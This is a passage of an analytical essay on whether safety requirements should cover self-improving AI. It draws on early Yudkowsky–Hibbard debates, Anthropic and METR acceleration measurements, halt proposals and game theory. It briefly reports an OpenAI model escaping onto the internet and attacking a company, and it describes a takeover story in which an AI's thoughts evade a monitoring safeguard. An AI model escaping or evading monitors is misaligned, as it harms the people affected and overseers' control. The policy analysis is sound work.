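Yudkowsky once doubted that any such rule could work. In May 2003 Hibbard called for a government agency to monitor AI development and compared its task to regulating cars and household chemicals. Yudkowsky (2003) replied on a mailing list that he could not write guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the problem well enough to have written the guidelines themselves. He did not think officials could tell from a design whether it was safe, and he saw no chance of forcing people who opposed the idea to build a Friendly AI. Later that month he challenged Hibbard to name one regulation "in enough detail to make it enforceable" that he believed would improve the chances of a safe outcome. Yudkowsky said that no supporter of regulation had yet met this challenge.

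Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered with a draft requirement that any learning machine able to perform at least *N* operations per second must start with human happiness as its only source of reward. He guessed that *N* should be about 10¹⁵. Experts on human behaviour would train the machine to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Learning programs that needed more than *N* operations per second but were in no danger of becoming intelligent could get exemptions case by case.

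He also explained how a government could enforce the rule. Powerful chips would detect when someone had connected too many of them, and would stop working without an inspection certificate. Police would cultivate informers, since an ambitious project needs many experts and some of them will quarrel. The government would either run the only legal project itself or license others and place inspectors in their teams. Treaties would create an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy.

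The part about happiness has the weakness Yudkowsky had already pointed out with his smiley faces, and inspectors would find it hard to check what a trained machine really valued. The part about computing power is much easier to enforce, because inspectors can count chips. But Hibbard's limit is now so low that it would cover a vast number of harmless computers. A single AI chip from 2022 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and at that speed it would need about 3,200 years to reach the 10²⁶ operations in California's law.

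Yudkowsky's challenge was easier to meet than he suggested, because his objections concern rules that tell people how to make an AI good. Officials do not need to understand an AI's morality to limit how fast it may change or how much computing power a project may use. They could, for example, require the counter he proposed. An inspector could check that a self-improving program had one, and Yudkowsky had written that a counter combined with a basic Friendliness goal gave an AI "a nonzero chance of safely handling a hard takeoff". He might have answered that reckless developers would disable it. That would make the rule imperfect, but it only had to improve the odds to meet his challenge.

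The modern rules partly meet the challenge. The Asilomar principle is too vague to enforce. SB 53 is enforceable because a court can compare a company's conduct with its published framework, but its effect on self-improvement depends on what the company wrote in that framework. The Beijing red line is specific, and a government could enforce it if it first defined an "improvement" and specified how closely a person must examine one before approving it.

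### Crossing a threshold before measuring it

A rule that depends on a threshold fails if people cross it without noticing. The Huxiu column compares gradual safety work to raising a dam as the water rises. This works if the water rises slowly and people can see it, but recursive self-improvement could make the water rise faster while automation leaves fewer people watching.

Anthropic has already encountered this problem. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was below the research threshold then in force, but added that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

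In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) traces what happened next through the documents Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. On 26 October the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already occurred. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. According to a document dated the day before, its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though this was somewhat uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the announcement was about a trend rather than that particular model.

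People with good access to the evidence disagreed about the date. METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that the pace in July was 1.97 times the old one, and thought it plausible that the company had crossed the line by then. But Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards no. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' report and thought the company had already crossed it. The difficulty is therefore partly delay and partly definition. Better data would have helped with the delay, but reasonable people could still disagree about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

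Outsiders are in a worse position. Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration is much clearer when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, so a regulator who studied only public models would see it late. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. OpenAI's threshold had even less outside scrutiny. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but none tested it for self-improvement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the tests are also becoming less informative.

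Similar doubts have arisen over other dangers. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network on an OpenAI model that escaped onto the internet and attacked another company. He said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how its threshold worked. In a separate announcement, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. Whether a company can rule out a danger is a better test for dangerous abilities, because the company then cannot treat missing evidence as evidence of safety.

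These rules partly answer the objection. Anthropic's policy lets the company act on what it expects without waiting for a completed trend. Yudkowsky's one-step rule requires safeguards before an AI needs them, which leaves some room for error, but that room shrinks as progress speeds up. Suppose a company starts work on a safeguard one doubling of capability before it will need it, and the work takes six months. If capability doubles every year, the safeguard is ready six months early. If AI research doubles that pace, the safeguard is ready just in time, and if the company also takes two months to notice, it is two months late. Companies would do better to set their margins in months and widen them whenever progress accelerates.

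They could also adopt a threshold that is easier to measure. A company knows how many AI-written changes to its training code no human has examined, but it can argue for months about whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. It could stop merging unexamined changes once the number reached a limit, a modern form of Yudkowsky's second counter. Like that counter, the limit would treat an important change the same as a trivial one, and engineers in a hurry might approve changes without reading them. But it would take effect before anyone had settled how fast AI was improving.

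## The case for confining safety work to the systems at hand

Many AI researchers have thought it a mistake to set safety requirements for machines that do not exist. They can hold this view and still believe that a superintelligence would be dangerous. They argue that nobody can test a system that has not been built, that safety work on such a system may not apply to the machines people eventually build, that AI already does harm, and that gradual progress will leave time to correct faults. For a long time they could also argue that self-improving AI was a long way off, but measurements from 2026 have made this much harder to believe.

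### Theory without experiments

In 2012 Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, imagined that the Singularity Institute had succeeded by its own standards. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*, an online discussion of his critique, reproduces the scenario. The institute builds a superintelligence and writes a formal argument that its utility function is Friendly. A hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people check the argument, and the institute switches the machine on. Karnofsky put the chance of a disaster above 90 per cent.

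He saw several ways to fail. The formal definition of safety might not capture what the programmers meant, or what they meant might itself be catastrophic in a way nobody foresaw. The goal might also be sound while the AI's model of the world contained a flaw that appeared only after the AI had changed its surroundings. He quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, who pointed out that after decades of practice, cryptographers still publish security proofs that turn out to be wrong or that define security wrongly.

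Karnofsky admitted he had no tight argument for his figure. His general reason was that complex plans usually fail when people cannot test and adjust them. One participant replied that not trying to build a Friendly AI would be worse, since an unfriendly one would then be almost certain. This is a good reason not to build a superintelligence carelessly, but it doesn't rebut the case for working on systems that allow experiments instead. Another participant feared that a botched attempt could be worse than none, because an AI that cares about people but has one value reversed might keep them alive in misery, while an indifferent one would kill them.

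Academic researchers had a further reason for caution. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) recalls sitting down at a 2017 meeting in Asilomar next to a woman who immediately asked him when the intelligence explosion would happen. He and other academics disliked such speculation. Earlier researchers had promised too much, and the field's reputation suffered during the "AI winters" that followed, so academics had learned to value rigorous results over predictions. They could apply this standard of evidence without believing that superintelligence was impossible.

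Conitzer now thinks AI can already do so much that the subject needs little speculation, but people still disagree about what they should prepare for. At an event in October 2026, his working group proposed very different precautions, and he thinks the members were imagining different machines. Some pictured a much stronger version of today's AI, which hacks computers and proves theorems. Others pictured AI that runs factories full of robots but reasons in terms people can understand. It is also possible that people would not understand the AI's concepts at all, and that asking for their views would be pointless. Better computer security would help against a stronger version of today's AI, but it might not help against AI that nobody can understand. Engineers cannot write a test for a machine when they disagree this much about what it would be.

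### Tools instead of agents

Karnofsky thought a kind of AI he called a tool would be safer. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than a person can but has no goal of getting anyone anywhere. It calculates the best route from its data and displays it, and the driver decides whether to follow it. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the car. Karnofsky thought that even a very general AI could work as a tool. It would calculate which action best served a stated aim and explain the result, without carrying out the action.

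Suppose a council asks such a tool for the quickest way to cut traffic, and it recommends closing the hospital. The council can reject the plan, change the question and try again. People can therefore use trial and error, which isn't possible when someone launches a superintelligent agent. Karnofsky also thought the Singularity Institute was increasing the risk by encouraging people to build agents.

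But the council can reject the plan only because it understands what closing a hospital means. If the tool produces 10,000 pages of instructions for rebuilding the city's power grid, the council may have to approve something it cannot follow. Anyone can also turn a tool into an agent by adding a program that carries out its recommendations, and companies have a strong reason to do so. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes employees in the chatbot period copying short pieces of code from the model into their own editors, which made the model a tool in Karnofsky's sense. The amount of code per engineer stayed flat until 2025, when Claude began to run code itself, and then started to climb.

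Karnofsky later described how his view of AI risk had changed in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016). He had assumed that AI experts had strong reasons to be unconcerned, and that the difference between tools and agents was probably one of them, but he gave up this assumption as he got to know the field. His change of mind was more about what experts believed than about the logic of his argument. An AI that can only give advice still does less harm by itself than one that acts, but few companies have been willing to limit their AIs to advice.

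### Work that goes out of date

Much of the detailed advice in *Creating Friendly AI* stopped applying once developers turned to neural networks. Someone who had spent ten years refining hand-written goal systems would have had little to offer the makers of language models. This is strong evidence that safety work done before a machine exists can fail to apply to the machines developers eventually build.

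However, work on present systems also goes out of date, and a safety method can fail to carry over even between two systems that already exist. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents built on Claude studied how a weak model could supervise a stronger one. Scores ran from 0 per cent, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100 per cent, the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 per cent in a week, and the agents reached 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours. But according to Anthropic, the agents' result "didn't transfer cleanly" to models of the size it sells.

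Safety work lasts longer when it doesn't depend on one design. For example, the rule that a system should not set the standard it is judged by applied to Eurisko in the early 1980s and applies now to a language model that grades changes to its own training. The transfer argument is therefore a good reason to avoid designing imaginary machines in detail, but a weaker reason to avoid thinking about later versions at all.

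### Present harms and slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for concentrating on present systems. They compare AI to electricity and expect its largest effects to take decades, because companies, workers and laws change slowly even when the technology improves quickly. They also think people can deal with many dangers without changing the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender wants to sell shoes or steal passwords, so a filter in the recipient's inbox may protect people better than another change to the model.

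Defences of this kind work whoever built the AI, and they are clearly needed. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in important software, the company's Mythos Preview model found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. People could not repair them fast enough, so repair became the hard part of defence. An engineer who repairs a hospital's server prevents a definite harm even if superintelligence never arrives, and if it does arrive, she has closed one way for it to get in.

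The weak point in the argument is that AI companies adopt AI quickly. A hospital has to satisfy regulators, retrain staff and replace old equipment before it can use a new model, while the team that built the model can use it the same day. AI could therefore transform AI research within a few years while most of the economy changes little. In that case, slow adoption elsewhere would give people less time than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

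### Hard and soft takeoff

The value of planning ahead also depends on how fast later versions arrive. Suppose people need four months to notice, trace and repair a fault. If a new version appears every year, they can finish before the next one, but if one appears every month, the system they are repairing will be four versions old by the time they finish.

In a May 2003 mailing-list message that Hibbard quoted in his reply, Goertzel wrote that people can use the safeguards Hibbard was proposing, such as government regulation and careful peer review, in a soft takeoff, but that a hard takeoff leaves no time for them. He thought much of what the Singularity Institute said was more relevant to a hard takeoff. He expected a "semi-hard takeoff", which he did not find very reassuring.

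Hibbard expected a soft takeoff. He thought the first intelligent machines could be decades away, and that years or decades more would pass before intelligence began to increase very rapidly. One reason was the grounding problem of connecting words to experience. In his view, a machine could not reason intelligently about horses unless it linked the word to the sight, sound, smell and touch of horses. He also thought a superintelligence would need a long time to acquire good judgment, as higher animals usually take longer to mature than lower ones.

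He concluded that regulating AI research in 2003 would be counterproductive, because the field had many experiments but nothing close to real intelligence. He expected the public to demand rules once machines began to surprise people. He hoped that safe AIs would later design and check other safe AIs, which assumes that safe behaviour carries over from one version to the next.

His guess of "decades" has held up fairly well, but his reason for it has not, because language models learned to discuss horses competently mostly by reading about them. He also argued only for waiting until machines showed real intelligence, at which point he wanted aggressive regulation. Anyone who accepts his reasoning and thinks that today's models are intelligent should therefore support aggressive regulation now.

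### How much AI research does AI do?

Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) explains that companies define recursive self-improvement differently. Some count any contribution that AI makes to improving models. Under that definition it began years ago, since people have long used one generation of models to write code for the next, as Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun points out. Others count only a fully autonomous process, which has not begun. It is more useful to ask how much of the work AI now does than whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

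Anthropic published the most detailed figures in *When AI builds itself* and in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which it released in September 2026.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits before February 2025 | More than 80 per cent in May 2026 | Counts lines, however trivial |
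| Code merged per engineer per day | The 2024 level | Eight times as much in spring 2026 | Overstates the gain in productivity |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26 per cent in late 2025 | 76 per cent in May 2026 | Claude judges what counts as success |
| Speed-up of code that trains a small model | About 3 times in May 2025 | About 52 times in April 2026 | Depends on how slow the original code was |
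| Share of AI research and development that Claude leads | Under 1 per cent in February 2026 | 26 per cent in August 2026 | Claude rates its own company's tasks |

In the speed-up test, a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. A company can check that result by timing the code.

The 26 per cent figure depends more on judgment. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) ("Claude already leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development"), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes how Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated each kind on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leading" a task means completing most of it from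 a high-level request while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy.

Using one model to rate another copy of itself could make the measured level too high or too low. Such a bias is less likely to explain a rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months, if Anthropic applied the same standard in February.

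### From more code to faster research

A researcher who produces eight times as much code does not produce eight times as much research. In a July note, METR (2026) estimated the difference with a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining two kinds of work. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI multiplies their code by 8, their total output rises by

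8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The other formulas METR tried also gave more than 2. All of them assume that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. Anthropic itself doubts this when it calls the eightfold figure an overstatement.

People's own estimates are not much more reliable. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic researchers was that Mythos Preview multiplied their output by about four, and the company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) had already found in experiments that developers can misjudge such effects. In early 2025, developers took 19 per cent longer to finish tasks with AI. In a later study, some of the same developers were 18 per cent faster with AI, but the margin of error ran from 38 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower. Newly recruited developers were only 4 per cent faster. METR thought the true gain could be much larger, because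 the experiment missed some of the developers and tasks that AI helps most.

METR's assessment of Anthropic avoided some of these problems by measuring the models instead of the people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

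The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that merges many benchmarks into one scale. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR could not say whether the 1.4 figure meant that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its rivals had tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks.

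METR then estimated how much of the acceleration came from AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and that other causes played a larger part in late 2025. That fits Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which found in April that three of four measures had sped up and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

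Outsiders can check parts of the benchmark estimate but not the 80 per cent figure, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. The public evidence that progress has accelerated is therefore much stronger than the public evidence about why.

### Tests outside Anthropic

METR also measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Anthropic's summary gives about four minutes for its best model in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and twelve hours a year after that. Anthropic estimates that the time horizon doubles roughly every four months, a rate that would take it from twelve hours to a working month of 160 hours in about fifteen months. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Kinniment and colleagues added far longer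 tasks in November 2026 and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

These figures depend on the tasks METR chooses. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. But neither set supports the view that progress has stopped.

The larger doubt is about work that a computer cannot grade. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

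### What people still do, and whose "self" improves

People at Anthropic still choose which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach, and they review code and supervise the agents. OpenAI seems to work similarly. *What "RSI" means* (Scribner, 2026) reports an employee's account that AI systems there train most new experimental models and correct much of their own work, but that people direct the experiments.

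AI is beginning to help with some of these choices. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had made a poor decision and asked models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's answer to the researcher's 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 51 per cent for the best model in November 2025. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' answers only about 20 per cent of the time. Always following the AI would therefore avoid some mistakes but replace many good decisions with worse ones.

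People already review little of what AI agents do. In August 2026, Anthropic's live monitor examined more than a billion decisions by agents and blocked about one in 47,000. Another monitor flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, of which about 50 reach a person. Improving this supervision is a job for people who prefer to work on present systems, and it would matter at least as much if those systems became able to build their own successors.

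In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. The agents in an AI company are usually many copies of the same trained model. To improve, they need a signal that distinguishes better results from worse ones, and somebody has to supply or change that signal. Salvaggio thinks that a closed group of similar agents would repeat its own habits, much as a microphone too close to its loudspeaker produces feedback.

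He describes a study in which researchers gave AI agents the questions from unpublished papers submitted to a 2026 conference. The agents had to plan the research, carry it out and evaluate the results, and the human authors then graded their work. The agents could build the software for an experiment, but they failed to choose good hypotheses or to start again when an approach had plainly failed. In Anthropic's experiment on weak supervisors, agents got close to the maximum score, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule for them. The agents in the conference study had no such score to pursue.

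Salvaggio is right that no single machine is improving itself. At present, a whole company improves, including its models, researchers, chips and tests. His objection weakens the image of a lone program rewriting its code overnight, but not the case for extending safety requirements to successors, because a dangerous successor is equally dangerous whether one program or a company's employees and their agents built it. His objection also suggests that the signal is a good place for safeguards, since whoever controls it decides what later versions get better at.

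### How fast it could go from here

AI that helps to build its successor is no longer remote, so the claim that planning for it is idle speculation is now much weaker. This does not show how fast takeoff would be. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why even doubling the pace of research implies a large change in how researchers work.

If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, a company moving at twice the normal pace makes an 81-fold gain in a year. If its computing power still only triples, its algorithms must improve 27-fold, which is three normal years' work. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing for experiments matter equally, so the pace of discovery rises with the square root of the labour. Tripling the pace then takes nine times as much labour. She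 settles on about ten, because researchers find the easiest ideas first, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

Cotra fears that this could compound very rapidly. Under the same assumptions, however, computing power could hold progress back. If AI multiplied labour by 100, discovery would go ten times as fast. With computing power still growing at its old rate, overall progress would be about 5.5 times the normal pace, and ten years' progress would take a little under two years. That is slower than a hard takeoff but much faster than the decades Hibbard expected. The figure could be lower if ideas become much harder to find, or higher if AI learns to get more from each experiment.

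Human work could also limit the pace. If AI did nine-tenths of a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would go only ten times as fast. Code review already limits the pace this way at Anthropic. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis.

Forecasters who expect a fast takeoff have moved their dates earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. They now think that an AI that a company would prefer to the best human research team will probably arrive in 2027. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up of that size by November was under 4 per cent even in their most aggressive model. A model that was so wrong over three months is weak evidence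 about the next twelve, though its error doesn't support expecting a slow takeoff either.

A slow takeoff also helps only people who can see it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version stated that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. An outsider who planned to act once the pace of research had doubled would have read that it had not, without learning how close Anthropic thought it was.

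None of these measurements weakens Karnofsky's objection to theory without experiments. A proof about an unbuilt superintelligence doesn't become more reliable because the machine may arrive sooner, and a faster pace leaves less time to find errors in the proof. But researchers can now use existing systems to study an AI that builds and improves another. Conitzer, using an ordinary account, asked an AI to train the largest language model it could from scratch. It did so from a single request and, when he asked for a better model, tried a series of improvements with some success. The resulting model was far weaker than the AI that built it.

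## The case for halting self-improvement until the requirements can be met

Some people believe that safety requirements must cover an AI's successors and that nobody can yet meet such requirements. They conclude that companies should stop using AI to build more capable AI until researchers can show that the results will be safe. They differ from supporters of graded rules mainly over the burden of proof. Graded rules let a company continue while its safeguards keep up with its AI, but a halt would require it to show first that the later versions will meet the standard.

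### Who wants a halt, and why

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, no matter who built it, so governments should stop anyone from building one. In 2001, Yudkowsky had instead urged designers to plan for the hardest version of the problem.

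Conitzer highlights a detail in the book's story about an AI that takes over the world. The AI's thoughts drift into a language whose content differs from that of human thought, much as scientific concepts differ from everyday ones. A safeguard that scans those thoughts for bad intentions then stops working, even though the AI makes no effort to evade it. The story illustrates how a safeguard that works on one version of an AI could fail on a later one, but it is not evidence that this will happen.

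A 2025 public statement, which CBS News reproduced, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. A company may not know beforehand which round of training will produce superintelligence, whereas a ban on self-improvement applies to how the company works, which it and its inspectors can observe.

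Jacob Coxon gave the idea much wider publicity when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He believed that researchers see the dangers but continue because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to continue.

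Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". The percentage is one person's guess, but his remark about the plan is better evidence because he leads the work and would know if a plan existed. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, however, so people can agree that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe and still disagree about whether to stop.

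### What governments heard, and what they signed

Most of the public statements that autumn asked for less than a halt. On 12 September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He thought companies should pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all", and proposed slowing down without stopping. According to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'* (2026), leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, welcomed the proposal two days later but called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient".

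On 21 September 2026, the office of Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Its 22 signatories included the leaders of Norway, Canada, Germany, Kenya and Singapore and the president of the European Commission. Nobody signed for the United States or China, where the leading companies are. The signatories asked companies to accept mandatory pre-release testing with independent evaluators, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could verify compliance and bring states together when AI crosses a capability threshold. They did not mention self-improvement or a halt.

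Campaigners tried to fill this gap within a week. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) welcomed the leaders' appeal and asked governments to limit recursive self-improvement until it can be done safely. The signatories, who included Omohundro, objected that companies set, measure and judge their own limits. They wanted governments to turn those limits into a common threshold that independent bodies would verify. They also wanted developers to have to show a regulator that their most capable systems were safe, including systems used only internally.

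The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, responded to the leaders on 28 September. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) asked countries to press companies to limit self-improvement immediately, "until the research to make it safe has been done". He said Türk had urged the same. He also wanted countries to invest in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China. "Limit" is weaker than "halt", and neither group specified how much self-improvement could continue.

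Governments and companies met again on 9 November and issued the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Teige (2026) reports in *Finland's AI Safety Push* that they pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. These measures are useful, but a model can pass every test before release after the company has already used it for months to build the next one.

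### Conditions for going ahead

A halt that lasts until self-improvement is safe requires people to specify what would make it safe. In October 2026 a working group tried to do this at an event organised by FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit. Conitzer, who took part, reports that the group's leader wanted a list of specific, achievable conditions for proceeding. One person could not imagine any reasonable list and declined to join in. The others were sceptical too, but over two sessions they filled a spreadsheet with conditions, assuming that several would probably have to hold at once.

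The conditions ranged from fairly concrete ones, such as repairing weaknesses in computer security, to very abstract ones, such as a deep understanding of how to align more advanced AI with what is good for humanity. The group also listed a condition somewhere in between, an assurance that the AI would not take over most of the universe by sending out space probes, and Conitzer does not think this was a joke.

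Conitzer believes the conditions varied so much because people imagined different outcomes. Self-improvement might stall after producing slightly better AI. If it continued, he distinguishes three levels: a stronger version of today's AI, AI that acts directly in the physical world for reasons people can follow, and AI that thinks in concepts they cannot grasp. At the first level, the AI would affect the physical world only through existing connections, so protecting automated laboratories would help. At the third, he compares asking for people's opinion to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. Although the dog can choose between dinner and a walk in the park, it cannot compare two countries it has never seen.

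Conitzer does not know of anyone who has worked out which level to expect. He notes that Anthropic's article on self-improvement plays down sudden change in industry and society, which does not sound like the third level and perhaps not even the second.

One proposal that might work at any level is to have AI do the research on aligning AI. Conitzer thinks some help from AI is a good idea but objects to handing over all the work. People's last piece of alignment work would then be building the AI that takes over the research, and they would have to get it right without knowing which outcome they were preparing for. He considers handing it all over better than nothing if self-improvement is going to happen anyway.

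The condition he most wants is a clear way of thinking about these questions, which is sensible but would be hard to write into a treaty. A temporary halt could become permanent by default if there are no agreed conditions for lifting it. But people who cannot say what would make a project safe are in a poor position to claim that it is already safe.

### Is it a Prisoner's Dilemma?

Some people at the event compared self-improvement to a Prisoner's Dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but if both act selfishly, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Others, including the researcher Geoffrey Irving, disagreed. Conitzer tested the comparison with a simple game.

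Two players, which might be companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts gains a benefit of 1, but gains nothing from the other player's AI. Each process does an expected damage of *r* to both players, so if both start, each player's expected damage is 2*r*. Because the game is symmetrical, the table gives only one player's score, with the result for *r* = 0.75.

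| | Rival starts | Rival refrains |
|---|---|---|
| You start | 1 − 2*r* = −0.50 | 1 − *r* = 0.25 |
| You refrain | −*r* = −0.75 | 0 |

If the rival starts, you lose 0.50 by starting too and 0.75 by refraining. If the rival refrains, you gain 0.25 by starting and nothing by refraining. You do better by starting in both cases, and so does the rival. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which you both start and lose 0.50, although you would both have had 0 by refraining.

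The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma only when *r* is between 0.5 and 1. Starting changes a player's score by 1 − *r* whatever the rival does, so each player gains by starting when *r* is below 1. If both start, each player's score changes by 1 − 2*r*, which leaves them worse off than if neither had started only when *r* is above 0.5. When *r* is 0.25, both players start and each gains 0.50. When *r* is 1.5, a player who starts alone loses 0.50, so neither has a reason to start.

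Conitzer then drops the assumption that the damage from the two processes adds up. Perhaps self-improvement always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. A second process would then add no risk to the first. With *r* = 1.5, you still lose 0.50 by starting alone. But if the rival has started, you lose 1.50 by refraining and only 0.50 by joining in, because the risk is the same either way and joining in brings you the benefit. There are now two stable outcomes: both players start, or neither does. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. When the damage doesn't add up at all, no value of *r* produces a Prisoner's Dilemma. Below 1, both players gain if both start, and above 1, each would rather refrain if the other does.

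Conitzer imagines two tenants who like candles and live in separate flats of a house that may have been built with extremely flammable materials. If the house is flammable, one tenant's candles will burn it down, so a tenant whose neighbour already lights them gains nothing by going without. The tenants might have formed the habit over years of lighting tiny, harmless candles, and kept it when the shops began to sell only large ones. Conitzer suspects that AI companies are in a similar position, since each is used to the others pushing ahead.

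He thinks the truth probably lies between the two versions. Suppose a second process adds half as much damage as the first. The game is then a Prisoner's Dilemma when *r* is between about 0.67 and 1, and has two stable outcomes when *r* is between 1 and 2. When *r* is above 2, neither player should start, whatever the other does.

The kind of game determines what an agreement has to achieve. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains by cheating even when sure the rival will comply, so an agreement needs penalties. In the flammable house, each tenant only needs to know that the other has put the candles away.

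The danger that Hubinger described would put *r* well above 1 for most people. If the chance of extinction is 10 per cent and a player considers extinction 100 times as bad as the benefit is good, *r* is 10. Starting then makes sense only if the rival will start anyway and a second process adds less than a tenth as much damage as the first. But the game also assumes that both players' AIs are equally dangerous. Amodei argues for staying in the race because a careful company can build safer AI and get its rivals to copy its methods. If he is right, Anthropic's participation could reduce the total damage, which no version of this game allows.

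### Binding the rivals

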